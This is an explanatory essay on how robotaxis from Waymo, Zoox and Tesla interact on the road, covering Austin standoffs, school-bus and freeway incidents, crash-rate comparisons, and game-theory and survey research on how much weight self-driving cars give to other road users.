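Other accounts differ in the details. 610 KONA's *3 Austin Texas Cybercabs “Fight” for Position on Busy Street*, which dates the event to 25 October, also says that the Waymo went round a stopped Cybercab and then met the Zoox. But in 凤凰网's *无人驾驶名场面！CyberCab、Zoox、Waymo三车堵在一条路上 谁也不让谁* (2026), a user-uploaded article on a Chinese news portal, the Cybercab reverses to make room. The article attributes this detail to the person who filmed the scene. World Journal's version is more detailed and fits 610 KONA's better, so it is probably right.

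Nobody has established why the Waymo kept coming. Instagram posts relayed by 610 KONA claimed that it was moving "aggressively" to make the Zoox back up. Waymo had by then made its driving more assertive, which is consistent with that claim, but the posts contain no evidence of what the software was doing.

A viewer cited by World Journal guessed instead that the Waymo mistook the front of the Zoox for its back and reacted as if it were following a car in the same direction. This is plausible but untested. Fox 7 Austin's *'Zoox' self-driving cars to roll out in Austin* describes the Zoox as "bidirectional", with sliding doors and seats that face inwards, so it has no obvious front. A car following another in traffic also closes the gap when the one ahead moves off, which is roughly what the Waymo did. But Zoox already operated in San Francisco, so Waymo's engineers had had the chance to learn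 what its vehicles look like.

What would self-interest look like on such a street? Suppose the Waymo can back into a space at a cost of 16 seconds to itself and 4 to the Zoox. If the Zoox backs up instead, it loses 40 seconds and the Waymo loses 10. (The numbers are invented.) With weight w on the other's loss, the Waymo should reverse if

16 + 4w < 10 + 40w,

that is, if w is above 1/6. A selfish Waymo would rather make the Zoox reverse, and the two cars together would then lose 50 seconds instead of 20. Even a little regard for the other car, an SVO angle of about 10°, would be enough to change the decision. If the Zoox is selfish too, it will also hold out, and the result is a standoff that comes from conflict.

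Identifying this pattern in Austin would require knowing how much room the Waymo had behind it, and none of the three accounts includes that detail. The Zoox tried to yield, so the two cars were not both simply holding their positions.

The space beside the Zoox matters more. If the Waymo could have driven through it, that would have been the quickest way out for both cars, so a planner should have chosen it at any w of zero or more. In that case, advancing on the Zoox was a mistake even for a selfish car, and the Waymo probably misjudged the gap, misread what the Zoox was doing or wrongly predicted what would happen next. If the gap looked wide enough on a phone screen but was too narrow, self-interest could still explain why the Waymo advanced. But a considerate car might also have crept forward if it expected the Zoox to back into a space further along.

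A convention would have helped in either case. Human drivers who meet this way usually settle it by gesture, or the one nearer a wide spot backs up. 凤凰网 also notes that people use gestures and eye contact, and regards the lack of any such "social protocol" between the companies' cars as the underlying problem. That diagnosis is reasonable for narrow streets in general but less certain for this one, because a rule about who reverses doesn't help a car whose software treats the standoff as a queue.

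### A Cybercab between two Waymos

The evidence for the November case comes from one passenger, Chase Dowling, who was riding in the Cybercab. *Wrong-lane Waymo leaves Tesla Cybercab sandwiched between two Waymos in Austin* (Alvarez, 2026) reproduces the photographs Dowling posted on X. One shows a Waymo stopped nose to nose with the Cybercab. Another, taken from the street, shows a second Waymo right behind the Cybercab. Dowling wrote that the first Waymo had turned right at the light "directly into the wrong lane" as the second came up from behind.

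The photographs show where the cars were, but Dowling is the only source for the order of events. Alvarez includes no statement from either company and does not say how the cars got free.

By Dowling's account, one car broke a convention as well established as any, the rule about which side of the road to drive on. A wrong turn like this is more likely to be a perception or planning error than an attempt to save time, since the Waymo ended up facing a car it could not pass.

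Even considerate software could not have made the Cybercab yield, because a Waymo blocked it at each end. The easiest way out might have been for the rear Waymo to back up first and the Cybercab to follow. Waymo's staff could in principle have arranged that, since the company ran both Waymos. A planner that minimises only its own car's delay would not back up to help another car, and even a considerate planner would have to predict that reversing would help.

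### One owner or several

The two cases involving only Waymos were not obviously milder than the two between rival companies' cars. If rivalry were the main cause of blocked streets, we would expect cars with a common owner to have noticeably fewer or milder conflicts. But two cases of each kind are too few for much of a comparison. Waymos also presumably meet other Waymos far more often than they meet Zooxes, so the rates of conflict per encounter could be very different even when the counts are equal.

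Ownership more clearly affects how these conflicts can be fixed. Billy Riggs, a University of San Francisco professor who studies self-driving cars, told KTVU that when a Waymo does something wrong, engineers patch the software and can update every vehicle in the fleet at once. Waymo could write a rule for two of its cars at the end of a cul-de-sac and install it in both the same day. If one of the cars were a Zoox, the two companies would have to adopt compatible rules, and each might prefer a rule that makes the other's car back up.

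Clearing the street may also be harder. In San Francisco, a worker got traffic moving after opening a Waymo's driver's door. Neither the Zoox nor the Cybercab has a steering wheel or pedals, so a worker in Austin could not have climbed in and driven one of them out of the way.

Meetings between robotaxis from rival companies should become more common as fleets grow. If two fleets on the same streets both double, chance meetings between them roughly quadruple. Dozens of Cybercabs went onto Austin's streets on 3 September 2026, according to the news-agency caption to a photograph by Gay (2026), in *Tesla Cybercab*. Alvarez reports that Tesla had more than 1,000 robotaxis registered in Texas by late October, and 凤凰网 puts Waymo's Austin fleet at about 250. Herger (2026), in *First Robotaxi Triell*, calls the October encounter the first filmed one with three companies, after earlier "duels", and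 says that companies trained these cars for erratic human drivers and not for one another.

Most encounters between robotaxis end without trouble. Infobae's *En video* (2026) describes clips that Tesla published with its safety report. In one, a Tesla robotaxi stops completely while a Waymo making a wide right turn swings partly into its lane. In another, at night, a Tesla robotaxi brakes for a car from Avride, a smaller operator, that pulls in too close from the right. The clips show cars from rival companies avoiding collisions without any arrangement between them, but Tesla chose them to make its own cars look good, so they are not evidence of which cars usually yield. Stopping would also have been the right choice for a Tesla that pursued only its own goals.

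### A crash in Phoenix for comparison

On 16 November 2026, two Waymos collided in Phoenix. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* reports Waymo's account that a truck travelling at over 80 mph in a 35 mph zone struck one of the cars while it was stopped at a traffic light. The impact pushed that car into the next lane, where it hit the second Waymo, and it also collided with the vehicle behind it. Neither self-interest nor a missing convention played a part in the collision. The police confirmed three injuries, one of them life-threatening, and said that speed may have been a contributing factor.

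This would be the most serious collision in a tally of those between robotaxis, but neither Waymo had a decision to make about the other. Two human drivers waiting at that light would have collided in the same way, and so would two self-driving cars, no matter how much weight they gave to others' goals. In San Francisco, however, the contact depended on the cars' planned movements, so a different plan by either car could have prevented it.

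### Other collisions and the federal record

Collisions between robotaxis and other machines are also rare. TechCrunch's *A Waymo robotaxi and a Serve delivery robot collided in Los Angeles* (2024) describes one from 27 December 2024. A sidewalk robot from Serve Robotics had crossed a street in West Hollywood, backed away from the kerb to correct its course and set off towards the ramp. A Waymo turning right braked hard but still hit it at 4 mph. The two machines stayed locked together for a minute, then drove away undamaged. The person who posted a video of the collision said the robot had run a red light, but the footage doesn't make that clear.

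A human supervisor was controlling the Serve robot remotely, as the company's rules for crossings required, so this was not quite a meeting of two planners. Waymo told TechCrunch that its software had correctly recognised the robot as an inanimate object, and that the software takes more care around pedestrians and children. That ranking is sensible, but it means that a machine gets less caution than a person. In the two-car example, reducing the penalty for a crash from 298 seconds to 28 lowers the confidence that a selfish planner needs before it goes, from 98% to 80%. Some of the damage would fall on the robot's owner, who has no say in how large the penalty is. Waymo has not said that its software works this way, and the hard braking shows that the car did try to avoid the robot.

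The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), collects crash reports from operators under its Standing General Order. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* reproduces one about a Waymo in Mesa, Arizona, in June 2025. Its narrative describes "a collision involving an autonomous vehicle", which suggests that the other party was automated too. The Waymo had stopped to pick up a passenger, who got in, then opened the front door and got out as the car began to move forward. The summary lists a speed of 6 mph and no reported injuries. If the passenger's exit set off the collision, the case has little to do with how two cars' planning systems interact.

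Federal reports are a poor way to count these encounters because they cover crashes and may omit standoffs without contact. Waymo (2025) notes that an amendment to the reporting order took effect after 16 June 2025, which complicates comparisons across that date. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the American insurers' research institute IIHS, found 68% fewer crashes per mile for Waymo than for human drivers, but says that current data collection isn't good enough to monitor a large expansion continuously.

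Fox 7 Austin reports that Austin's city dashboard listed 238 incidents involving self-driving vehicles between July 2023 and 25 March 2026, including near misses and blocked traffic. The categories Fox 7 Austin lists do not distinguish robotaxis that blocked one another from those that blocked other road users.

That leaves four described encounters, one of which involved contact. GSMinfo reports that Waymo alone provides about 500,000 paid rides a week. More encounters have certainly occurred, since Herger mentions earlier duels and most standoffs presumably end before anyone starts filming. These four came to light because somebody found them funny or annoying, so they can't show how often such encounters happen or whether rivals' cars block one another more often than cars from the same fleet do.

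### Whether rival fleets can talk to each other

According to a user-uploaded article on 凤凰网, robotaxis from different brands cannot communicate or coordinate with one another in any form. Such an article is weak support for so broad a claim, though nothing in the accounts of the Austin encounters contradicts it. Waymo and Serve both told TechCrunch that they had been in touch after the event to avoid similar collisions, but a conversation between employees takes far longer than an encounter between vehicles at a kerb.

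A pilot project in Seattle comes closest to a shared channel. Marketplace's *Cities look to prevent robotaxis from rolling into emergencies* (2025) reports that emergency dispatchers in San Francisco and Phoenix email robotaxi companies about incidents, and the companies are then supposed to keep their cars away. Seattle, which can have 800 dispatches a day, wants to send the data directly to the cars. It is working with the Open Mobility Foundation, a nonprofit whose data standard many cities use to manage shared bikes and scooters. Waymo and Zoox are advising the project.

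The pilot carries messages from a city to cars, but not between cars. A city can use it to notify every fleet that a street is closed, but a Waymo can't get a warning through it that the Zoox in front is about to run out of room. Still, a city has an advantage as the sender, because it gains nothing by claiming that one company's car should go first. Cities could use the same kind of feed to mark narrow streets and the direction that has priority on each, so no company would have to trust a rival's messages.

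Austin could not require robotaxi companies to use such a feed. Fox 7 Austin reports that Texas cities can't make their own laws for self-driving vehicles, so the city mostly supplies information, such as maps of school zones and traffic plans for special events. For a street as narrow as the one in the October video, a one-way sign might work just as well, and human drivers could read it too.

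## Waymo's decision to make its cars more assertive

By late 2025, Waymo had changed its software so that its cars gave way less readily, as Bindley (2025) reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*. Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at Waymo, told her that the company had been trying to make the cars "confidently assertive". He said that Waymo needed this to expand in San Francisco, where the streets get very busy, and that overly passive cars disrupt traffic.

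His example was a delivery truck stopped in the lane. Drivers may not cross a double yellow line, but they also shouldn't obstruct traffic, and a human driver would cross the line to get round the truck. Waymo's cars now do the same. Jennifer Jeffries, a regular passenger, once spent several minutes in a Waymo behind a double-parked car while people unloaded furniture. She used to avoid Waymos downtown and now finds that they manoeuvre as well as an Uber driver, though they sometimes pass other cars closer than a human would.

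The cars also behave differently now at four-way stops, where every road has a stop sign and drivers go in order of arrival. In an interview for NPR's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?*, Bindley said that Waymos used to let the other driver go whenever two cars arrived together. Now a Waymo that arrives first is more likely to go.

Some people outside the cars were less pleased. Marc Schreiber was on a crosswalk when a Waymo began to accelerate as soon as he had cleared its front. At a four-way stop with several lanes, a Waymo set off alongside the car next to it instead of waiting its turn. Police in San Bruno pulled over another after an illegal U-turn. Ludwick would not comment on specific incidents, and said that Waymo designs its cars to respect the rules of the road. These are anecdotes, and some may be ordinary errors. The car that made the U-turn, for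 example, may have missed the sign. The evidence for Ludwick's side is no better, because he gave Bindley no figures for how much delay the passive cars had caused.

### Playing chicken with a car that always stops

Ludwick's argument depends on what other road users learn to expect. In the two-car example, if car A always yields and B's driver knows it, B should always go, and A loses time whenever they meet. In heavy traffic, the car behind B can take the next gap too, and A may wait a long time. Two cars that always yield do even worse when they meet each other, because both lose time and neither takes the gap. Such meetings become more common as a fleet grows.

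*Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) applies the game of chicken to pedestrians and self-driving cars. In a summary of his argument, Millard-Ball says that pedestrians give way on most streets today, even where the law gives them priority, because they have far more to lose and can't rule out that the driver is drunk or looking at a phone. According to Scientific American's *How Pedestrians Will Defeat Autonomous Vehicles*, custom reinforces this, because stepping out is riskier where pedestrians normally wait.

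A small calculation shows how a reliable car changes the outcome. (The numbers are invented.) Suppose that waiting costs a pedestrian t seconds, that being hit is as bad as losing C seconds, and that the car fails to stop with probability e. The pedestrian should step out if

e × C < t.

With t = 10 and C = 1,000,000, the pedestrian steps out if fewer than 1 car in 100,000 would fail to stop. If 1 human driver in 10,000 would fail, the expected loss from stepping out is 100 seconds, so the pedestrian waits. If 1 self-driving car in a million would fail, the expected loss is 1 second, so the pedestrian goes. The car's best response to a person in the road is to brake, so the pedestrian always wins. TransportXtra's *self driving cars will pave way for people friendly streets says study* quotes Millard-Ball calling such cars "fundamentally unable to win the game of chicken".

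The argument holds only if the car obeys the law, never stops monitoring the road, and has enough distance to see the pedestrian and brake. Pedestrians must also be able to tell which cars drive themselves. The Drive's *Pedestrians Could Bully Self-Driving Cars into Traffic Jam Hell* reports that Millard-Ball expected the difficulty of telling them apart to hold people back at first, while most cars still had human drivers. Waymos are easy to recognise by their conspicuous roof sensors.

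Millard-Ball considers three possible outcomes. Pedestrians could take over city centres, with cars dropping people off at the edge. Cities could protect traffic with fences and fines for jaywalking. Or people could keep driving themselves, because a human driver still has some power to make pedestrians wait. He also applies the reasoning to interactions between cars. A self-driving car could cut in front of another and rely on the other to brake, and congestion would get worse if many did so.

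The slow-car experiment by Soni and Fox offers a little support for this. The participants who caused its three emergency stops said afterwards that they would have been less aggressive without a person on board who could stop the car. They pushed in because they knew the car would stop, as Millard-Ball predicts, but three stops in a laboratory are weak evidence.

Michieli and Badia (2018), in *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, modelled a cyclist at a pedestrian crossing where the law required cyclists to get off and walk. The cyclist can wait, walk or ride across, and knows whether the approaching car drives itself. They scored each outcome, with −500 for riding into the path of a car that doesn't stop and 20 for riding past one that does. In their mixed equilibrium, the cyclist always rides in front of self-driving cars, which always stop.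 With human drivers, the cyclist waits 94% of the time and the driver stops 97% of the time. In their simulation, collisions became rarer as the share of self-driving cars rose.

Michieli and Badia then added a fine of 15 for crossing out of turn and raised the score for waiting to 15. With both changes, the only equilibrium was for the cyclist to wait and the car to go. The fine alone would not have been enough, because it reduces the score for riding past a stopped self-driving car from 20 to 5, which is still more than the original score of 3 for waiting in front of one. The model therefore gives little guidance on how large a real fine should be. The cyclist's boldness also follows from the scores they chose, which make stopping the better option for a self-driving car whatever the cyclist does.

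Making Waymo's cars more assertive can't stop pedestrians from taking advantage of them as long as the cars still brake for anyone who steps out. It can help more with other drivers. If a Waymo moves off early and visibly, the other driver's best choice is to brake, and drivers who have seen this happen will stop counting on Waymos to wait. But if the other driver doesn't notice or is trying the same thing, both vehicles go, as Google's test car and a bus did in 2016.

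### Whether assertive means selfish

Assertiveness alone doesn't show that the cars are "putting their own needs first", as Bindley writes, which would mean a lower weight on others (w). Suppose a Waymo and five cars behind it wait three minutes for a delivery truck, losing 18 minutes in total. If crossing the yellow line when the road is clear delays one oncoming car by a few seconds, a planner with equal regard for everyone (w = 1) would cross. Going promptly after arriving first at a four-way stop also helps both vehicles, because the other driver expects it and hesitation delays both.

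Even the Waymo that set off alongside the vehicle next to it may not have harmed anyone, since that vehicle was already blocking the cross traffic. The car's behaviour in Schreiber's case is harder to defend. Accelerating the moment a pedestrian has cleared the front of the car saves the passenger perhaps a second, and the pedestrian bears most of the risk if he stumbles or turns back. A planner with a lower w would be more likely to accelerate this early.

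Waymo may therefore have reduced the weight its planner gives to other road users, removed caution that had benefited nobody, or done some of each. Ludwick's argument about disruption fits only the removal of useless caution. His remarks don't show whether or how Waymo changed the planner's objective.

### Too eager or mistaken about the scene

A car that drives on when it should have waited may have valued progress too highly, or its software may have failed to recognise the situation. Suppose a planner comes up behind a stopped vehicle and estimates a probability r that it must not pass, perhaps because the vehicle is a school bus letting children off. Passing saves t seconds. The planner treats passing wrongly as a loss of L seconds, most of which falls on other people. It should pass if

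r × L < t, or r < t / L.

With t = 20 and L = 100,000, the planner passes if r is below 1 in 5,000. If engineers double the weight on delay, the threshold rises to 1 in 2,500. If the software then estimates r at 1 in 3,000, the original planner waits and the retuned one passes, so the higher priority on progress causes the pass. But if the software estimates r at one in a million when children really are getting off, both planners pass because of a recognition error. Investigators with the car's logs could distinguish these cases by replaying the scene with a larger L and checking whether the car still passes.

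The two faults can also combine. A very passive car that doesn't recognise a school bus may still wait behind it, so the error does no harm. Once engineers have taught the car to go round stopped vehicles, the same error can put it next to children crossing the road. Any such retuning therefore needs care, though none of the accounts of the incidents below attributes them to Waymo's retuning.

### School buses

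Drivers in the United States must stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, but Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to stay stopped. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports 23 violations recorded by the Austin school district and nine in Atlanta since May 2025, none of which involved a collision. *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Reuters, 2026) describes a violation in Austin in which the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing.

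Waymo updated the software on every affected car by 17 November 2025 and filed a formal recall in December, covering about 3,000 vehicles, but violations continued. On 6 November 2026, NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports from NHTSA's filing that most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after the update. It stresses that opening an inquiry is not a finding. Most of the school year came after the update, so later incidents could outnumber earlier ones even if the update had reduced their rate. Waymo told Reuters it had received no citations since March 2026.

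Reuters describes the defect as passing a bus "after initially slowing or stopping". Planning software that gave too much weight to avoiding delay could cause this, but so could software that detected the bus and misread its signals. The best-documented case points to misreading. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) summarises preliminary findings by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). On 12 January 2026 in Austin, a Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus. It sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

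The car had already waited, and it moved only after a person gave it wrong information. Giving progress a lower priority would not have helped unless the car had also been designed to allow for that information being wrong. Waymo also seems to have treated the wider problem as one of recognition. According to *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?* (Lung and Carlson, 2026), the company met with the Austin school district to discuss collecting data on the buses' light patterns. Too few details of the other violations are public to say whether they had the same cause.

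A collision outside a school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026 is more directly relevant to the question of priorities. A girl ran into the road from among queuing cars, and a Waymo hit her, causing minor injuries. According to Waymo, as quoted by Blad, the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph. Waymo used a model to estimate that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph.

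If that is right, the car recognized the child and reacted quickly. The remaining concern is how fast it approached a queue of cars outside a school, where children might be hidden. Driving more slowly would have delayed the people in the car by a few seconds and given the child more protection. Waymo's comparison presumably starts the human driver at the same 17 mph, so it doesn't account for the choice of speed. NHTSA said it would examine how the cars are meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times.

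### The freeway traffic break

On 6 November 2026, California Highway Patrol officers were running a traffic break on Interstate 280 in San Francisco, holding back traffic while others cleared debris from the road. A driverless Waymo tried to get past them. Potter's *A Waymo Robotaxi Tried To Pass Police Cars. It Didn't Go Well* describes a passenger's video in which the car edges towards an opening near the patrol cars and hesitates. An officer swerves into the gap, and the Waymo drops back into the stopped traffic. The Highway Patrol said it had not been in contact with Waymo about the incident.

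The video doesn't show why the car did this, but a failure to recognise the traffic break seems likelier than haste. Getting past the police would have taken the car towards the debris, so a planner that recognised the situation would have had reason to wait even if it put the car's own goals first. The hesitation also fits software that couldn't tell whether the patrol cars were a barrier or slow vehicles to overtake. Giving progress too much priority could still have contributed if the software was uncertain and its threshold for moving was too low.

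On 10 November, three Waymos entered a closed construction zone on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, and Waymo stopped freeway rides in its other markets too (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). To get the ban lifted, Waymo must convince the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles (CBS News, *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*).

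Waymo had already recalled 3,871 vehicles in June after similar incursions in the spring. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) quotes the recall filing, which says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone or may have been "inappropriately prioritizing" the avoidance of other freeway hazards. In the second case, a car might swerve away from one hazard into a lane full of road workers because it ranked the two risks badly, not necessarily because it put speed first.

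The ban also gives Waymo a commercial reason to avoid endangering road workers, because trips without freeways can take longer and cost more. When Bindley wrote her article, police in California could not cite a driverless car. Freedom Bunker reports that rules adopted in April 2026 let police cite the company and let the DMV impose restrictions like this one.

### Emergency crews

In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of self-driving vehicles about interference with emergency crews. dpa-AFX's *U.S. Auto Safety Agency Orders Autonomous Vehicle Developers To Address Emergency Response* (2026) reports that he described a "clear pattern" of vehicles driving into emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and fire engines, and failing to respond properly to flashing lights, cones, smoke and fire. He said these were not rare edge cases and asked the developers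 to propose solutions by the end of the month. He did not name any company in the letter.

Morrison's complaint covers two opposite kinds of behaviour. Some cars drive into emergency scenes when they should stop. According to Police1's *Driverless Waymo tries to pass CHP traffic break*, a Waymo once drove through a Los Angeles police standoff while officers held a suspect at gunpoint. Others stop when they should move, like the Waymos that froze in San Francisco's power cut, and can block an ambulance. Making every car more cautious would reduce intrusions into emergency scenes but probably increase blockages, and making them more assertive would do the reverse.

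Better recognition could reduce both. A car that doesn't respond to cones or smoke has probably failed to recognize them, and one recall supports this. Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026) reports that Zoox recalled more than a hundred vehicles in July 2026 because they had failed to identify smoke, after one drove into an active emergency.

### The collision in Denver

On 27 August 2026, an empty Waymo on a test drive stopped in a traffic lane on West 8th Avenue in Denver. CBS Colorado's *Denver drivers question Waymo behavior after chain-reaction crash* reports that Mark Kibler, driving a van directly behind it, stopped in time and honked, and that seconds later Alfredo Arrieta's car hit the van and pushed it into the Waymo. Both drivers had minor injuries.

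Kibler said the Waymo had stopped for no reason and that he saw nobody crossing. Waymo said the car had slowed steadily and stopped for a pedestrian waiting at the kerb, who then crossed safely. There was no marked crosswalk, but state law requires drivers to yield to pedestrians even at unmarked intersections (Westword, 2026). The police cited Arrieta for following too closely and found no indication that the Waymo had caused the crash.

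If Waymo's account is accurate, the software recognised the pedestrian and yielded as the law requires. The stop still put the drivers behind at some risk, because many human drivers would not have stopped for someone on the kerb, so those behind would not have expected it. A planner that counts everyone's losses should include that risk. But Kibler did stop, and a driver who leaves enough room can stop too, so the crash is weak evidence that Waymo's cars yield too much. If there was no pedestrian, the car braked because of a recognition error.

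The evidence that robotaxis brake unnecessarily is stronger. According to workplace injury records that TechCrunch obtained and Engadget cited, Waymo and Zoox test drivers suffered dozens of injuries in 2025, including sprains and whiplash. The most common cause was sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there. Such stops come from false alarms, like those that halted Cornell's Skynet in 2007. Giving progress more priority might prevent some of these stops, but it would also make the car slower to brake for real debris.

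### Crash rates

The most useful independent comparison comes from the insurers' institute IIHS. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) read the descriptions in federal crash reports and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. They compared Waymo's rate of such crashes per mile, based on mileage Waymo supplied, with the rate of police-reported crashes for human drivers in the same areas and years.

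| Who calculated it | Waymo driving covered | Benchmark | Result for Waymo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teoh and colleagues, IIHS | About 50 million driverless miles, 2021 to 2024 | Police-reported crashes of human drivers in the same areas and years | 68% fewer crashes; 81% fewer injury crashes |
| Waymo, reported December 2025 | About 100 million driverless miles | Human drivers | 91% fewer crashes with a serious injury or worse |
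| Waymo, reported November 2026 | Its miles without a human driver | Human-driven vehicles | 95% fewer serious crashes; 82% fewer injury crashes |

The institute's figure is equivalent to 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). It is based on 64 Waymo crashes. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than human drivers* reports that Waymo's rate was 76% lower in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, the city Ludwick had in mind when he explained the retuning. In Austin it was 4% higher, but the sample was small. The institute also estimates that about half of all crashes by human drivers are never reported to the police. If some of those would have met the standard that Teoh and colleagues applied to Waymo, the comparison understates Waymo's advantage.

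Teoh and colleagues also found that other vehicles rear-ended Waymos 40% less often than they rear-ended human-driven cars. This counts against the idea that the older, more passive Waymos constantly caused crashes behind them. They may still have caused plenty of delay, which crash reports don't measure.

None of these figures can show whether the retuning made the cars safer or more dangerous. The IIHS data end in 2024, before Bindley's report and before Waymo offered freeway rides to the public. The newer figures come from Waymo itself, with the latest reported by Potter (2026) in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. They appear to pool all its driverless miles, so a recent change in behaviour would alter them only slowly. A direct test would compare crashes per mile shortly before and after the update in the same city. Even that would miss the school-bus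 violations and the traffic break, because a car can put other people at risk without hitting anyone.

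## Cars that put their own passengers first: surveys, settings and speed profiles

Waymo decided for its passengers how readily its cars should give way. Car makers could instead let customers decide by picking a model or a setting. Surveys suggest that many people would then pick a car that protects them, even though they think a car that counts everyone equally is more moral.

The best-known evidence comes from *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, a 2015 preprint by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan that the journal Science published in 2016. They ran six online surveys of 1,928 US residents in total, recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks, and paid 25 cents each. The surveys described crashes in which a self-driving car could save pedestrians only by killing its own passenger.

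| Survey | People | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 182 | Is it more moral to sacrifice one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians? | 76% said yes |
| 2 | 451 | Should the car sacrifice its passenger to save between 1 and 100 pedestrians? | 23% approved when it would save one; approval rose with the number saved |
| 3 | 259 | How likely are you to buy each car, if a family member is riding with you? | Median of 19 out of 100 for the car that minimises deaths, 50 for the one that protects its passengers |
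| 4 | 267 | How would you divide 100 points between several algorithms? | The one that kills its passenger to save ten got a median of 50 for morality, 50 for use in other people's cars and 33 for buying |
| 5 | 376 | Should the law require the sacrifice? | Average agreement below 50 out of 100 in every scenario |
| 6 | 393 | How likely are you to buy a self-driving car with and without such regulation? | Median of 21 with it, 59 without it |

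The weight on others (w) measures the gap between what people call moral and what they would buy. If a passenger's life counts as 1 and each pedestrian's counts as w, a car should sacrifice one passenger to save n pedestrians when w is above 1/n. At w = 1, a choice between one passenger and one pedestrian is a tie, so the low approval for that case in the second survey is weak evidence of selfishness. In the third survey, the protective car would kill 10 or 20 pedestrians to save two passengers. Someone who prefers that car gives each pedestrian less than a fifth of a passenger's weight when 10 would die, and less than a tenth when 20 would.

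The respondents rated imaginary cars and may not represent the US population. Even the protective car got a lukewarm rating of 50. Bonnefon and colleagues warn that the answers reflect opinion at the very start of a public debate and may change.

### Why the answers form a social dilemma

A social dilemma is a situation in which each person gains by acting selfishly, but everyone would do better if nobody did. My safety depends on my car's programming when I ride in it, and on other cars' programming when I am in their way. So I am safest if my car protects me and everyone else's car minimises deaths. If every buyer reasons like this, the streets fill with cars that protect their own passengers, and more people die.

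Governments often solve such problems by law, and Bonnefon and colleagues give compulsory childhood vaccination as an example. But their respondents disliked the legal solution too. They were more willing for the law to require a sacrifice from software than from a human driver, but average agreement was only about 40 out of 100 even when the software would save ten people.

Bonnefon and colleagues conclude that regulation may be necessary but could also lead to more deaths, by discouraging people from adopting cars that are safer in every other way. Suppose that self-driving cars of any kind would prevent 10,000 deaths a year, and that a rule about sacrificing passengers would prevent 50 more. If the rule delayed the cars by one year, it would take 200 years to save as many lives as the delay lost. These figures are made up, but the rule's benefit is likely to be comparatively small because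 such crashes are so rare. The length of the delay is harder to estimate, because robotaxi passengers don't buy the car and may not think about its crash programming when they book a ride.

Other studies found people less self-protective. In the virtual-reality experiment reported in *Human decisions in moral dilemmas are largely described by Utilitarianism* (2017), participants could stay in a lane that led off a cliff or steer into a group of figures. They were consistently willing to drive off the cliff to save five or more, and about half would do so to save one. Participants were in no real danger, so these results may overstate their willingness to sacrifice themselves.

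People's choices also depend on whose position they imagine themselves in. *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas* describes earlier experiments by Frank and colleagues, who asked some people to imagine being the passenger and others the pedestrian. Those who imagined being the passenger were more willing to sacrifice the pedestrian, but most of them still chose to sacrifice the passenger. In the sixth survey by Bonnefon and colleagues, every respondent imagined being in the car, which may partly explain why regulation was so unpopular.

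### Programming a car in advance

Some experiments suggest that people become more considerate when they program a car instead of driving it. In *Human Cooperation When Acting Through Autonomous Machines*, De Melo, Marsella and Gratch (2019) tested this in five experiments with 1,225 volunteers, using a much milder dilemma.

Pacific Standard's *Will Autonomous Vehicles Make Us Better People?* describes a first experiment in which 96 Americans each played a game with three other people. When their simulated cars stopped, each player decided whether to turn on the air conditioning, which made that player more comfortable but wasted energy, to everyone's detriment. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by being selfish whatever the others do, but all do worse if everyone is selfish than if everyone cooperates. The players made this choice ten times, simultaneously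 and without communicating. Half of them decided in the moment, as if driving, and the other half programmed their car's choice beforehand.

People who programmed their cars were significantly more likely to leave the air conditioning off. Carne reports in *User-programmed autonomous vehicles favour cooperation over competition* that this held regardless of participants' social values, so the difference was not simply due to kinder people being in the programming group. The second experiment supported the explanation that programming makes the immediate selfish reward less prominent in people's minds, so they think more about the wider effects. The difference persisted when people could reprogram their cars during the game, and it appeared again in an abstract game with no cars. Participants also adjusted their programs in response to how others behaved.

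Gratch said in the USC Institute for Creative Technologies' *Programming Autonomous Machines Ahead of Time Promotes Selfless Decision Making* (2019) that the team had expected the opposite, because earlier work suggested that people care less about others when they act through a human representative. Later, *The Influence of Automation and Culture on Human Cooperation* also reported more cooperation among people who programmed a vehicle in advance. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found a similar effect in another game, but notes that results in this field seem to depend on the situation.

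The two sets of results are compatible because the stakes differ. People choosing a car to buy are also deciding in advance, so planning ahead doesn't make everyone put others first. But it is much easier to give up cool air for the common good than to give up a family member's life. Most decisions in traffic are closer to the air-conditioning choice, since they delay somebody by a few seconds, and for those decisions the findings of de Melo and colleagues are encouraging.

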